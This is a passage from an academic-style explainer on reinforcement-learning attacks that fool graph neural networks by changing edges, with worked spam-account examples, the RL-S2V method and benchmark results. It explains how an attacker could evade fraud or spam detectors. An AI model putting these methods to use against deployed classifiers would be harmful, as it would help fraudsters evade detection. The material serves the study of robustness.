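# Reinforcement-learning agents for black-box evasion attacks on graph neural networks

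## Background: node classification, black-box attacks and sequential decisions

A graph neural network (GNN) computes an output for each node of a graph from the node's own features and those of nodes a few links away. GNNs can sort papers in a citation database by subject, score customers for credit or find spam accounts in a social network. People with a stake in the output can often change the graph. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how a fraudster can evade a fraud detector by faking connections with several high-credit customers. An attack like this, which changes the input of an already trained model, is called an evasion attack.

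Some evasion attacks use a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, to choose changes to the graph. The agent alters the graph, submits it to the trained model and adjusts its behaviour according to the output, without access to the model's internals. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first such agent, RL-S2V. Simpler search methods can also work from outputs alone, so the case for an agent depends largely on whether its benefits justify the training it needs.

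### Node classification on a small graph

Node classification is the task of predicting the classes of a graph's unlabelled nodes from the nodes' features, the links between them and a few known labels. For example, among five accounts in a social network, T, S1 and S2 send spam, while G1 and G2 are genuine. T is friends with S1, S1 with S2, and G1 with G2. Each account has one feature, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how spam-like its posts look. It is 1 for S1 and S2, −1 for G1 and G2, and −0.3 for T, whose owner writes carefully. A moderator has labelled S2 and G2, so the task is to predict the classes of T, S1 and G1.

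The most common victim in this literature is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave its update rule:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and $\tilde A = A + I$ also links every node to itself. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ has entries $\tilde d_v$, each equal to the number of neighbours of node $v$ plus one. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. For a single node, the rule adds up its own row and its neighbours' rows, each divided by $\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}$, and then applies the weights.

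Kipf and Welling's usual model stacks two such layers and ends with a softmax, which turns each node's final numbers into class probabilities. With two layers, features from two links away reach the output. One layer is enough to follow by hand. Suppose that training has produced the weights (1, −1), so that a node's two outputs are $z$ for spam and $-z$ for genuine, and leave out the nonlinearity. T has one neighbour, giving $\tilde d_T = 2$, and S1 has two, giving $\tilde d_{S1} = 3$. Then

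$$z_T = \frac{-0.3}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \cdot 3}} \approx 0.258$$

and the softmax gives T a spam probability of 0.626. The model labels T correctly, on the strength of its friend.

Now T befriends G1. T, S1 and G1 all have $\tilde d = 3$, so

$$z_T = \frac{-0.3}{3} + \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{3} = -0.1$$

The spam-sending friend and the genuine one cancel out, T's careful posts decide the matter, and the spam probability falls to 0.450. One new edge has changed the label. Five accounts form ten pairs, and the attacker could flip any of them, adding the edge where there is none and deleting it where there is one:

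| Single change | Spam probability of T | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.626 | Spam |
| Delete T–S1 | 0.354 | Genuine |
| Add T–G1, or add T–G2 | 0.450 | Genuine |
| Add S1–G1, or add S1–G2 | 0.600 | Spam |
| Delete S1–S2 | 0.668 | Spam |
| Add T–S2 | 0.756 | Spam |
| Add S2–G1, add S2–G2, or delete G1–G2 | 0.626 | Spam |

Three of the ten flips succeed and three have no effect. Linking S1 to G1 lowers T's score slightly, even though the new edge does not touch T, because S1 counts for less in T's sum when it has more edges.

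T is the target node, whose predicted label the attacker wants to change. The GCN is the victim model, a trained network whose parameters stay fixed during the attack. In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes with chosen features and edges, without changing the existing nodes or edges. For example, adding an account with feature −1 and T as its only friend would lower T's spam probability to 0.413.

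### Evasion, poisoning and exploratory attacks

In the example T makes its new friend after training, so the weights stay at (1, −1). A poisoning attack changes the data on which the owner trains the model. Had the friendship existed before training, the weights themselves might have come out differently. Jin and colleagues cover both cases with one formulation. The attacker looks for a perturbed graph $\hat G$ that minimises an attack loss,

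$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal{L}_{atk}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

and the difference lies in the graph $G'$ used for training. If $G'$ is the clean graph, the attack is evasion; if $G'$ is $\hat G$, it is poisoning. The second case is much more laborious to search, since each candidate change calls for a new training run, whereas an evasion attacker can test a candidate with one pass through a fixed model.

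Research on spam filters and intrusion detection supplies an older vocabulary for attacks. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) separates causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and exploit mistakes the classifier already makes. One exploratory attacker is a spammer who replaces common spam words with rarer synonyms to get past a filter. This is now called evasion, but the exploratory category is wider. It also includes someone who sends spam from a victim's forged address so that bounced messages flood the victim's inbox, without having to fool a classifier.

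An exploratory attacker in this sense also does not have to query anything, because prior knowledge of the training data and algorithm may be enough. Barreno and colleagues reserve the name "probing" for attacks that use the classifier as an oracle and learn from its answers. A reinforcement-learning agent that queries a trained GNN carries out a probing attack, and for such agents "exploratory attack" has the narrower meaning of an attack that learns by probing a trained model and does not alter its training data.

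### What the attacker can observe

A query is one submission of a graph to the victim model and the output it returns. Dai and colleagues rank attackers by how much information they get back from the model.

White-box access gives the attacker everything, including the gradients of the model's loss. With score feedback, the next level down, a query returns a probability or score for every class. An attacker who tries the edge S1–G1 learns that T's spam probability has dropped from 0.626 to 0.600, which hints that S1's friendships matter. With label-only feedback, the attacker doesn't get this hint, because the same query returns only "spam", as it would for seven of the ten possible flips. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, calls attacks that use score feedback score-based and those that use label-only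 feedback decision-based.

The lowest-ranked attacker may query the model on some nodes but has to attack others. It must choose an edge for T without ever querying the model on T, so it can't try candidates until one works. It needs a rule learned elsewhere that also works on T. In principle, this setting gives a trained agent its clearest advantage over a search that starts afresh for each target.

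Black-box access means that the attacker sees the model's outputs but not its architecture, parameters or gradients. The term leaves the attacker's knowledge of the graph largely unspecified. Jin and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who lacks the training labels as well as the parameters, but can read the full adjacency matrix and every node's features. That much access to the graph is plausible for a citation database, but much less so for a private social network.

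Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. For instance, an attacker who has the training labels can train a surrogate model, compute gradients on it and hope that the resulting changes also fool the victim model. Definitions vary. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, tie the gray-box setting to access to training data and labels, while Vassilev and colleagues also include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

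### The attack as an optimisation problem

Dai and colleagues state the attacker's problem as follows. Given a victim model $f$, a graph $G$ and a target node $c$ with true class $y$, find a modified graph $\tilde G$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde G}\ \mathbb{I}\big(f(\tilde G, c) \neq y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{I}(G, \tilde G, c) = 1$$

The first indicator equals 1 when the model labels the target wrongly. The second, called an equivalency indicator, equals 1 when the target's true class is unchanged in the modified graph. Without it the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could succeed by turning T into an honest account, which the model would correctly label "genuine".

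They offer two ways to enforce the constraint. If a gold-standard classifier exists, it can judge both graphs, as a moderator could confirm that T still sends spam. Usually there is none, and the attacker has to keep the modification small and local: at most $m$ changed edges, all between nodes no more than $b$ links apart. The limit on changes is the perturbation budget. Ngo and colleagues write a version that also counts altered features:

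$$\sum_{u}\sum_{j} |X_{uj} - X'_{uj}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

A small budget is only a proxy for leaving a node's true class unchanged, and what counts as small depends on the node. One extra edge doubles T's number of friends but would barely change an account with two hundred. Some researchers therefore add a local limit. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that stops any node's degree from growing by more than a fraction of its original value, such as half. With a limit of half, T could not add a friend.

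The term "targeted" can mislead because papers define it differently. Jin and colleagues call an attack targeted when it aims at chosen nodes. Dai and colleagues' attack also aims at chosen nodes, but they call it non-targeted because any wrong class counts as success.

The problem is hard because there are so many candidate changes. An attacker can flip any of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs in a graph with $n$ nodes. Five accounts give ten single changes and 45 combinations of two. A citation graph with 2,708 nodes has about 3.7 million pairs, and a budget of three edges allows some $8 \times 10^{18}$ combinations. Restricting the search to the target's surroundings greatly reduces the number of candidates, since edges outside the model's reach have no effect on the target, but the number of combinations still grows steeply with the budget.

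The effect of one change can also depend on another. Deleting the friendship between G1 and G2 does not, on its own, change T's spam probability. Once T has befriended G1, the same deletion lowers that probability from 0.450 to 0.413, because G1 has fewer friends and so weighs more in T's sum. An attacker who tested flips one at a time and discarded those with no effect would miss this deletion.

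The standard attack on image classifiers follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A black-box attacker cannot compute this gradient without the model's parameters. If the model returns only labels, the attacker cannot usefully estimate the gradient from small changes to the input either, because the label stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary.

Some of the difficulty would remain even with white-box access. An edge is either present or absent, so a gradient method has to treat the entries of the adjacency matrix as continuous numbers between 0 and 1. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that the gradient, because it is local, can have the wrong sign for a complete flip. They also show that it describes each edge separately, although changing two edges together may have the opposite effect. They therefore search the discrete space directly with a genetic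 algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations and recombines the best. Their argument supports using discrete search instead of gradients, but does not by itself support reinforcement learning over other kinds of search.

### The attack as a sequence of decisions

A reinforcement-learning agent builds the modified graph one change at a time. The formal frame is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, define by a set of states, the actions available in each state, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Applied to the five accounts with a budget of two edges, the vocabulary works out like this:

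- **State:** the graph as modified so far, together with the identity of the target. The first state is the original graph with T marked.
- **Action:** a pair of accounts whose edge the agent flips. An attacker who runs only T could not end a friendship between G1 and G2, and a realistic action set would leave that flip out.
- **Transition:** the change from one state to the next. Here it involves no chance, since adding T–G1 always yields the same graph.
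- **Reward:** a number that the agent receives after an action, for instance 1 if the model labels T genuine after the final flip and 0 otherwise.
- **Horizon:** the number of steps before the process ends, here two.
- **Return:** the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end, with a reward $k$ steps further on multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Over short horizons $\gamma$ is often 1.
- **Policy:** the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ when it assigns probabilities.

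With score feedback, the agent could receive a reward at every step equal to the drop in T's spam probability. Adding T–G1 would then give a reward of 0.176 and deleting G1–G2 a further 0.037. With $\gamma = 1$, the return would be 0.213, the total drop. With label-only feedback and a single reward at the end, the agent has to infer which of its two actions led to the reward.

The order of the flips doesn't affect the final graph, but choosing them one at a time lets the agent make several choices among millions of pairs instead of one choice among $8 \times 10^{18}$ combinations. The agent can also learn from many targets at once. Each target defines its own MDP, and Dai and colleagues train a single decision rule across all of them so that it might apply to nodes not seen in training.

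The attacker can work out every transition itself, but must query the victim model to find the reward. Darvariu and colleagues note that model-free methods, which learn purely from sampled interactions, need more interactions than methods equipped with a model of the process. For an attacker, this means more training queries, which are used to learn the policy, as distinct from attack queries, which are used afterwards on a given target.

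### Q-learning and actor-critic methods

Q-learning estimates how good each action is and then picks the best. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The algorithm starts from arbitrary estimates and, after an action that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, corrects the relevant one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

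The step size $\alpha$ controls how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose all estimates begin at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the agent deletes G1–G2, then adds T–G1 and receives a reward of 1. The estimate for the addition rises to 0.5, while the estimate for the deletion stays at 0. The next time the agent deletes G1–G2 from the original graph, the best action in the resulting state has an estimated value of 0.5, so the estimate for the deletion rises to 0.25. Over repeated episodes, a reward at the end thus raises the estimates for earlier actions. With a table of values and discrete actions, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. No table could hold all modified versions of a real graph, so attack agents train a neural network to estimate $Q$, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

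Actor-critic methods adjust the policy directly. The actor is a policy with trainable parameters, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. Raw returns are a noisy guide, because a poor action may happen to precede a good one. A second component, the critic, therefore estimates the value function $V_\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, to serve as a baseline. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the difference as the advantage:

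$$Adv_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

If an untrained actor has a budget of one edge, chooses evenly among the ten flips and receives a reward of 1 for success, the original graph has a value of 0.3, because three of the flips succeed. Adding T–G1 has an advantage of 0.7 and linking S1 to G1 has an advantage of −0.3, so the actor should choose the first more often and the second less. Darvariu and colleagues caution that carefully constructed random search and evolutionary strategies have proved viable alternatives to model-free reinforcement learning for finding policies, which matters for any comparison with simpler attacks.

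### The benchmark graphs

Much of the work on attacking GNNs uses three citation networks, in which nodes are documents and edges are citations. Kipf and Welling give their sizes:

| Number of | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Edges | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |

The features record the words in each document, and Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected. They train on 20 labelled documents per class (140 in total on Cora and 60 on Pubmed) and test on 1,000 others. The graphs are sparse, with an average of about four neighbours per document on Cora, fewer than three on Citeseer and four and a half on Pubmed, so even a budget of one edge allows a considerable change to a typical node's neighbourhood. All three graphs are homophilous, meaning that linked documents tend to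 share a class, as the spam accounts do in the small example.

Ngo and colleagues still use these graphs in their 2026 benchmark, along with two in which linked nodes often differ in class and one much larger graph. They measure attacks by the misclassification rate, the share of evaluated nodes that the model labels wrongly, and count only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. The choice of targets can make an attack look more effective than it is. Ngo and colleagues report that most earlier studies used 10 nodes that the model classified with the widest margin, 10 with the narrowest and 20 chosen at random. This selection may include few well-connected nodes, whose many links make them harder to attack. The 2026 benchmark's 50 targets include 10 nodes with the highest degree and 10 with the lowest.

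Models for these graphs are usually trained in the transductive setting, where the model has the entire graph during training, including the test nodes but not their labels. This creates a separate problem for evasion attacks, because a model could achieve perfect robustness simply by memorising the clean graph. To avoid this, Akhondzadeh and colleagues train on one part of the graph and add the test nodes later, which is closer to the situation of a spam filter that must classify accounts created after it was trained.

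## RL-S2V: changing edges with label-only feedback

RL-S2V, the first reinforcement-learning agent for attacking GNNs, needs no information from the victim model except the class it predicts for the target in each graph that the attacker submits. Dai and colleagues named the agent after reinforcement learning and structure2vec, the type of GNN it uses to represent the graph. Darvariu and colleagues credit Dai and colleagues' 2018 paper with formalising the problem as well as proposing a solution.

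RL-S2V extends a method from *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (2017), which trains a Q-function to solve problems such as set covering by choosing one node at a time. Both methods have to deal with delayed rewards, and the rules learned by the earlier method remained effective on graphs much larger than those used in training. A program can compute the value of a set cover directly, but an attacker must query the victim model to find out whether a modified graph works.

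### The decision process and its reward

The attacker has a budget of $m$ edges and a target node $c$ with true class $y$. As in the five-account example, the state is the target together with the graph as modified so far, and an action flips the edge between two nodes. After $m$ changes the process stops, and the final graph $\tilde G$ earns the reward

$$r(\tilde G, c) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(\tilde G, c) \neq y \\ -1 & \text{if } f(\tilde G, c) = y \end{cases}$$

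All earlier rewards are zero, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. Only the final graph therefore has to go to the victim model, so the attacker needs one query per training episode, whatever the budget.

The number of steps is fixed, so when fewer than $m$ changes are enough, the agent can fill the remaining steps with dummy edges that leave the graph unchanged. In DeepRobust, an open-source library that includes an adapted version of the original code, the agent can do this by picking the same node for both ends of an edge.

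The label $y$ in the reward is the target's true class, which may differ from the class that the model predicted before the attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the reward more loosely, as a reward for changing the target's label. The two descriptions are equivalent if the model classified the target correctly at the start, but if the model already mislabels it, the reward based on the true class gives the agent +1 for leaving the graph unchanged.

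Using true labels also requires the attacker to know more. The owner of the spam account T knows that T sends spam, but an attacker who trains on a thousand other people's accounts needs a label for each one. The attacker could use the model's predictions on the clean graph instead, but some of them would be wrong.

With score feedback, the attacker can use the model's loss on the target as the final reward instead of ±1. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true class. In the five-account network, adding T–G1 and deleting T–S1 both earn +1 under label-only feedback, since either change makes the model label T genuine. With the loss as the reward, the deletion earns more, at 1.04 against 0.80. Failed changes also earn different rewards. Linking S1 to G1 gives a loss of 0.51, slightly above the 0.47 of the unchanged graph,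 while linking T to S2 gives only 0.28. The agent still receives this reward only at the end; ReWatt and NIPA later introduced rewards at every step.

Dai and colleagues trained the agent with Q-learning, which they found more stable than an actor-critic method in preliminary experiments. Because the transitions are deterministic and the agent receives a reward of ±1 at the end, the optimal value of an action is +1 if the agent can still reach a successful final graph after taking it, and −1 if it cannot. A neural network trained on a limited number of episodes will usually give estimates between these two values.

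### Choosing an edge in two steps

A graph with $n$ nodes has $n^2$ ordered node pairs, and a Q-learning agent would normally have to score all of them before each change. Cora has 2,708 nodes, which gives about 7.3 million pairs. RL-S2V avoids scoring every pair by choosing the two ends of an edge one after the other.

The derivation starts from the fact that a maximum over pairs is a maximum of maxima:

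$$\max_{u,v} Q^*\big(s,(u,v)\big) = \max_u \Big[ \max_v Q^*\big(s,(u,v)\big) \Big]$$

The bracket depends only on the state and the first node $u$, so the agent can learn it as a function in its own right. Writing $Q^{1*}$ for this function and $Q^{2*}$ for the value of the completed pair gives

$$Q^{1*}(s,u) = \max_v Q^{2*}(s,u,v)$$

$$Q^{2*}(s,u,v) = r + \max_{u'} Q^{1*}(s',u')$$

where $s'$ is the state after the agent has flipped the edge between $u$ and $v$. After the last change there is no next state, and $Q^{2*}$ is simply the final reward. To choose an edge, the agent scores all $n$ nodes with $Q^{1*}$ and takes the best, then scores all $n$ possible partners with $Q^{2*}$. It computes $2n$ scores instead of $n^2$, or 5,416 on Cora.

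In the five-account network with a budget of one edge, any one of three flips makes the model mislabel T: deleting T–S1, adding T–G1 or adding T–G2. T, S1, G1 and G2 each belong to at least one of these pairs, so each has a $Q^{1*}$ of 1. S2 belongs to none of them and has a $Q^{1*}$ of −1, so the agent can rule out every flip involving S2 at once. If the agent chooses T first, $Q^{2*}$ is 1 for S1, G1 and G2 and −1 for S2.

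The two-step choice gives the same result as scoring every pair if both functions are exact, but a trained network only approximates them. If the network scores a node too low in the first step, the agent never considers that node as a starting point and may miss a good edge. Moving from $n^2$ scores to $2n$ saves computation but does not in itself reduce the number of queries to the victim model, because the agent scores nodes with its own network.

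### One Q-function for all targets

An attacker could train a separate Q-function for each target, but that would amount to a fresh search every time. Dai and colleagues instead train one set of parameters $\theta$ to maximise the total reward over all $N$ training targets:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[ r(\tilde G_i, c_i) \big]$$

Here $\tilde G_i$ is the graph that results when the agent follows its Q-function on target $c_i$.

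For this to work, the Q-function must describe nodes in terms that carry over from one target to another. A table of node names would not do, since knowing that the edge T–S1 is worth deleting says nothing about an account elsewhere in the network. RL-S2V uses structure2vec to give every node $v$ an embedding, a list of numbers computed from its features $x(v)$ and its surroundings. The embedding starts at zero, and the network updates it over $K$ rounds:

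$$\mu_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{relu}\Big(W_3\, x(v) + W_4 \sum_{u \in \mathcal N(v)} \mu_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. After two rounds, an embedding reflects the features of the node and its direct neighbours, and each additional round includes nodes one link farther away. Unlike a GCN, structure2vec uses the same weights and the node's own input features in every round.

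The agent summarises the state by adding up the embeddings of the nodes around the target and attaching the target's own embedding. It then scores a candidate first node from that node's embedding and the summary:

$$Q^{1}(s,u) = W_1\,\sigma\big(W_2^{\top}[\mu_u,\ \mu(s)]\big)$$

$Q^2$ has the same form, but it has its own weights and takes the second node's embedding as an additional input. With a budget of $m$ edge changes, the method would in principle need $2m$ functions, one for each of the two node choices at each step, but Dai and colleagues found that two functions were typically enough.

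Because the weights apply to features and neighbourhoods, the agent can learn a rule such as "delete the link to the neighbour that most resembles the target" and apply it to a node it has never trained on. This requires the attacker to know the features and links of every node used in the calculation, even though RL-S2V treats the model as a black box.

### Deleting one edge on four graphs

The node experiment uses GCNs trained on Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed, with 1,000 targets on each. A fourth graph, Finance, records one day of transactions at an e-commerce business. It has about 2.4 million nodes and 8.1 million edges, and the nodes represent buyers, sellers and credit cards. The model classifies transactions as normal or abnormal, and the attack has 812 targets.

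Although the decision process allows the agent to add edges, in this experiment it can only delete one, and the edge must lie within two links of the target. Dai and colleagues compare RL-S2V with three other attacks under the same limit:

- **Random deletion** removes a permitted edge at random, without consulting the model.
- **The gradient attack** has white-box access and changes the edge for which the gradient of the loss is largest.
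- **The genetic algorithm** runs for 10 rounds with 100 modified graphs, which it recombines and mutates, meaning that it alters them at random. It needs score feedback to rank them by loss.

They also ran an exhaustive search, which tries every permitted deletion and so gives the lowest accuracy that any attack could achieve within the limit. The table shows the victim model's accuracy on the targets:

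| Attack | Feedback needed | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.67% |
| Random deletion | None | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.44% |
| Gradient | White-box access | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.33% |
| Genetic algorithm | Scores | 63.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 85.96% |
| RL-S2V | Labels | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.43% |
| Exhaustive search | Labels | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.22% |

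On Cora, the model classified 810 of the 1,000 targets correctly before the attack. Exhaustive search brings this down to 707, so most targets withstand the loss of any single nearby edge. RL-S2V brings it down to 712. A useful measure of success is the share of the achievable drop in accuracy:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before attack} - \text{accuracy after attack}}{\text{accuracy before attack} - \text{accuracy after exhaustive search}}$$

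For RL-S2V on Cora, this share is 9.8 divided by 10.3, or 95%. It is 98% on Citeseer, 88% on Pubmed and 94% on Finance. Random deletion achieves 24% on Cora and between 11% and 44% on the other graphs, so the agent has learned something about which edges matter.

RL-S2V has less of an advantage over the stronger baselines. It performs about as well as the genetic algorithm on these four graphs, although Darvariu and colleagues summarise the evaluation as favouring RL-S2V. RL-S2V fools the model on 10 more targets on Citeseer and about four more on Finance, the genetic algorithm fools it on five more on Pubmed, and the two tie on Cora. Gaps this small mean little, because each method has a single accuracy figure and no measure of variation between training runs. RL-S2V's stronger advantage is that it matches the genetic algorithm using labels alone. But exhaustive search also needs only labels,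 and by construction it does at least as well on every graph.

The experiment is also too easy to reveal much about the genetic algorithm. Akhondzadeh and colleagues blame this kind of search's poor reputation on design choices in the 2018 version, particularly its loss function and how it mutates candidates. They report that their redesigned search lowers accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. Yet on the four graphs here, the 2018 version came within 1.2 percentage points of the best possible result. Even a badly designed search will usually find a good edge to delete when the attacker can delete only one from a small set.

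Dai and colleagues tried a cheap defence as well. They removed random edges at every step of the victim model's training, so that the model would learn to rely less on any one link. The model's accuracy on unmodified graphs hardly changed, and RL-S2V still did most of its damage:

| Drop in accuracy under RL-S2V | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.9 points | 9.8 points | 7.1 points | 3.24 points |
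| Training with random edge removal | 7.4 points | 8.9 points | 6.6 points | 2.75 points |

### What exhaustive search costs

In the node experiment, the agent has a budget of one edge. It still chooses the two ends separately, but it doesn't have to plan for a second edge, anticipate how changes will interact or work out which change earned the reward. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the agent can recognise a vulnerable edge, and barely tests the difficulties that a sequential formulation is meant to handle.

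An attacker who can query the model on the target can more easily find a successful deletion by testing each edge in turn. Suppose the target has three neighbours and each of these has three further neighbours, all different, giving 3 + 9 = 12 edges to test. The attacker deletes one edge, submits the graph, checks the label and restores the edge before trying the next, using at most 12 queries. If only one deletion works, a search in random order finds it after 6.5 queries on average; if three work, it finds one after 3.25. If none works, the attacker knows after 12 queries that no single deletion will succeed, which a trained agent cannot establish.

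For a thousand such targets, the total is at most 12,000 queries. RL-S2V uses one query per training episode, so training for 12 episodes per target takes as many queries as the complete search. Dai and colleagues do not report how many training queries the agent used, though later comparisons of query counts help to fill this gap. They do report that, after training, the time needed to propose one attack grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. The genetic algorithm looks even less efficient in this example, because with 100 candidates over 10 rounds it may evaluate up to 1,000 graphs to choose among 12 edges.

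The search can take fewer queries if each query returns the labels of all nodes, which a GCN computes together. The attacker can then test one deletion against every target at once. Cora has 5,429 edges, so 5,429 queries would solve the one-edge problem for all 1,000 targets, at fewer than six queries per target. An agent can also share information between targets. DeepRobust's code records the result for every target each time it evaluates a modified graph, and one of its functions collects the targets that the model mislabels on that graph.

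A target can have many more candidate edges if one of its neighbours has hundreds of links. Larger budgets also make exhaustive search slower. Twelve edges give 66 pairs and 220 sets of three, so an attacker who may delete up to three edges has 298 options. That is still manageable, but adding edges gives far more options. On Cora, a target with three neighbours could form a direct link with any of 2,704 other nodes, and there are about 3.7 million ways to choose two of them. An agent that could plan several additions without trying every combination would have an advantage.

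The 2018 node experiment does not show whether RL-S2V can do this. Dai and colleagues note that exhaustive search with two deletions would lower accuracy to 60% or less, but they decided against larger budgets because removing two links from a node with few neighbours might change its true class.

*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on larger budgets, though in a different setting. It uses RL-S2V as a baseline on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and edges, and allows it two, four or six edge changes. The success rate is the share of initially correct targets that the model mislabels after the attack. On DBLP, a graph of authors and their publications, and on IMDB, a graph of films, this rate rises with each increase in the budget for four of the five victim models. On ACM, a graph of research papers, it does so for three of the five.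 The exceptions can be large. Against the SeHGNN model on ACM, the rate rises from 16% with two changes to 50% with four, then falls to 13% with six.

A larger budget cannot make the best possible attack worse, because the attacker can always use up the surplus by changing an edge and changing it back. A fall from 50% to 13% therefore points to a failure in learning or using the policy. The comparison puts RL-S2V at a disadvantage in one respect, since Dai and colleagues designed it for graphs with only one type of node and edge. Even so, the success rate falls at some point as the budget grows in four of the 15 combinations of graph and model, so the agent does not reliably succeed more often with a larger budget.

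### Targets that the attacker cannot query

The case for RL-S2V is stronger when the attacker can't query the model on the target, because exhaustive search is then impossible. Dai and colleagues tested this by training the agent on the first set of targets, then having it choose one edge to delete for each node in a second set without further queries. The second set has 500 targets on each citation graph and 800 on Finance.

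| Accuracy on the second set | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.6% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 91.88% |
| Random deletion | 68.0% | 78.4% | 79.0% | 90.75% |
| RL-S2V | 66.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 89.10% |
| Exhaustive search | 62.6% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 88.88% |

Exhaustive search appears here only as a limit on what is possible. On Cora, RL-S2V lowers accuracy by 5.2 percentage points out of a possible 9.4, which is 55% of the achievable drop, compared with 95% on the targets it trained on. The other graphs show a similar loss, apart from Finance:

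| Share of the achievable drop | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V, training targets | 98% | 95% | 88% | 94% |
| RL-S2V, unseen targets | 66% | 55% | 68% | 93% |
| Random deletion, unseen targets | 46% | 19% | 15% | 38% |

The high share on Finance is based on few cases. Only about 24 of the 800 Finance targets are vulnerable to a single deletion, and RL-S2V finds about 22 of them. On Cora, the agent succeeds on a net 26 of 500 targets, while random deletion succeeds on nine.

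These results are the best argument for training an agent. Once trained, it can attack further targets without more queries, so the average number of queries per target falls as the number of targets grows. The gap between 95% and 55% suggests that part of the agent's success on its training targets came from learning about those particular nodes and did not carry over to new ones.

The transfer is fairly narrow, however, because the new targets are in the same graph as the old ones and the same trained GCN classifies them. The experiment does not show whether the policy would work on another citation graph or against a model with different parameters. It also does not show how well the agent would attack nodes added to the graph after training, because the GCN had access to the whole graph during training.

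Random deletion is also a weak baseline. Dai and colleagues did not compare RL-S2V with simple rules that need no queries, such as cutting the link to the neighbour with the most similar features. A more elaborate method, GF-Attack, from *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021), chooses edges by estimating how much each change would disturb the way a GNN mixes features across the graph. It calculates this from the adjacency matrix and the features, without the model's parameters or predictions, so it needs no training queries.

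A separate experiment shows that an RL-S2V policy can transfer to new graphs. Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs, each with one, two or three connected components (separate pieces), and trained structure2vec models to count the components. Since a simple algorithm can do this exactly, they could rule out any change that altered the true count. The agent trained on 1,500 graphs and then attacked 150 others without queries.

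Against a victim model with five rounds of message passing, the agent reduced accuracy on unseen graphs of 40 to 50 nodes from 98.7% to 44.7%, while random changes reduced it to 87.3%. In this case, the attack worked at least as well on unseen graphs as on the training graphs, where accuracy fell from 97.9% to 49.5%. In two of the published examples, the agent fooled a model with four rounds of message passing by connecting nodes that were four links apart.

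This setup favours transfer more than the citation graphs do, because all the graphs come from the same random process and the agent's Q-function has the same type of architecture as the victim model. Transfer also failed in one setting. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, against a model with five rounds, accuracy on the unseen graphs fell only from 97.3% to 92.0%.

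## ReWatt and NIPA: rewards at every step

RL-S2V's agent gets its reward only after the last change, so after several changes it has to work out which ones helped, which is the credit-assignment problem. Suppose an agent attacking T in the five-account network may make two changes. It first deletes S1–S2, which raises T's spam probability from 0.626 to 0.668, and then adds T–G1, which lowers it to 0.487. The model now labels T genuine and the agent receives +1, although the first change worked against the attack. Even an agent with exact value estimates would rate the deletion at +1, because the attack can still succeed afterwards.

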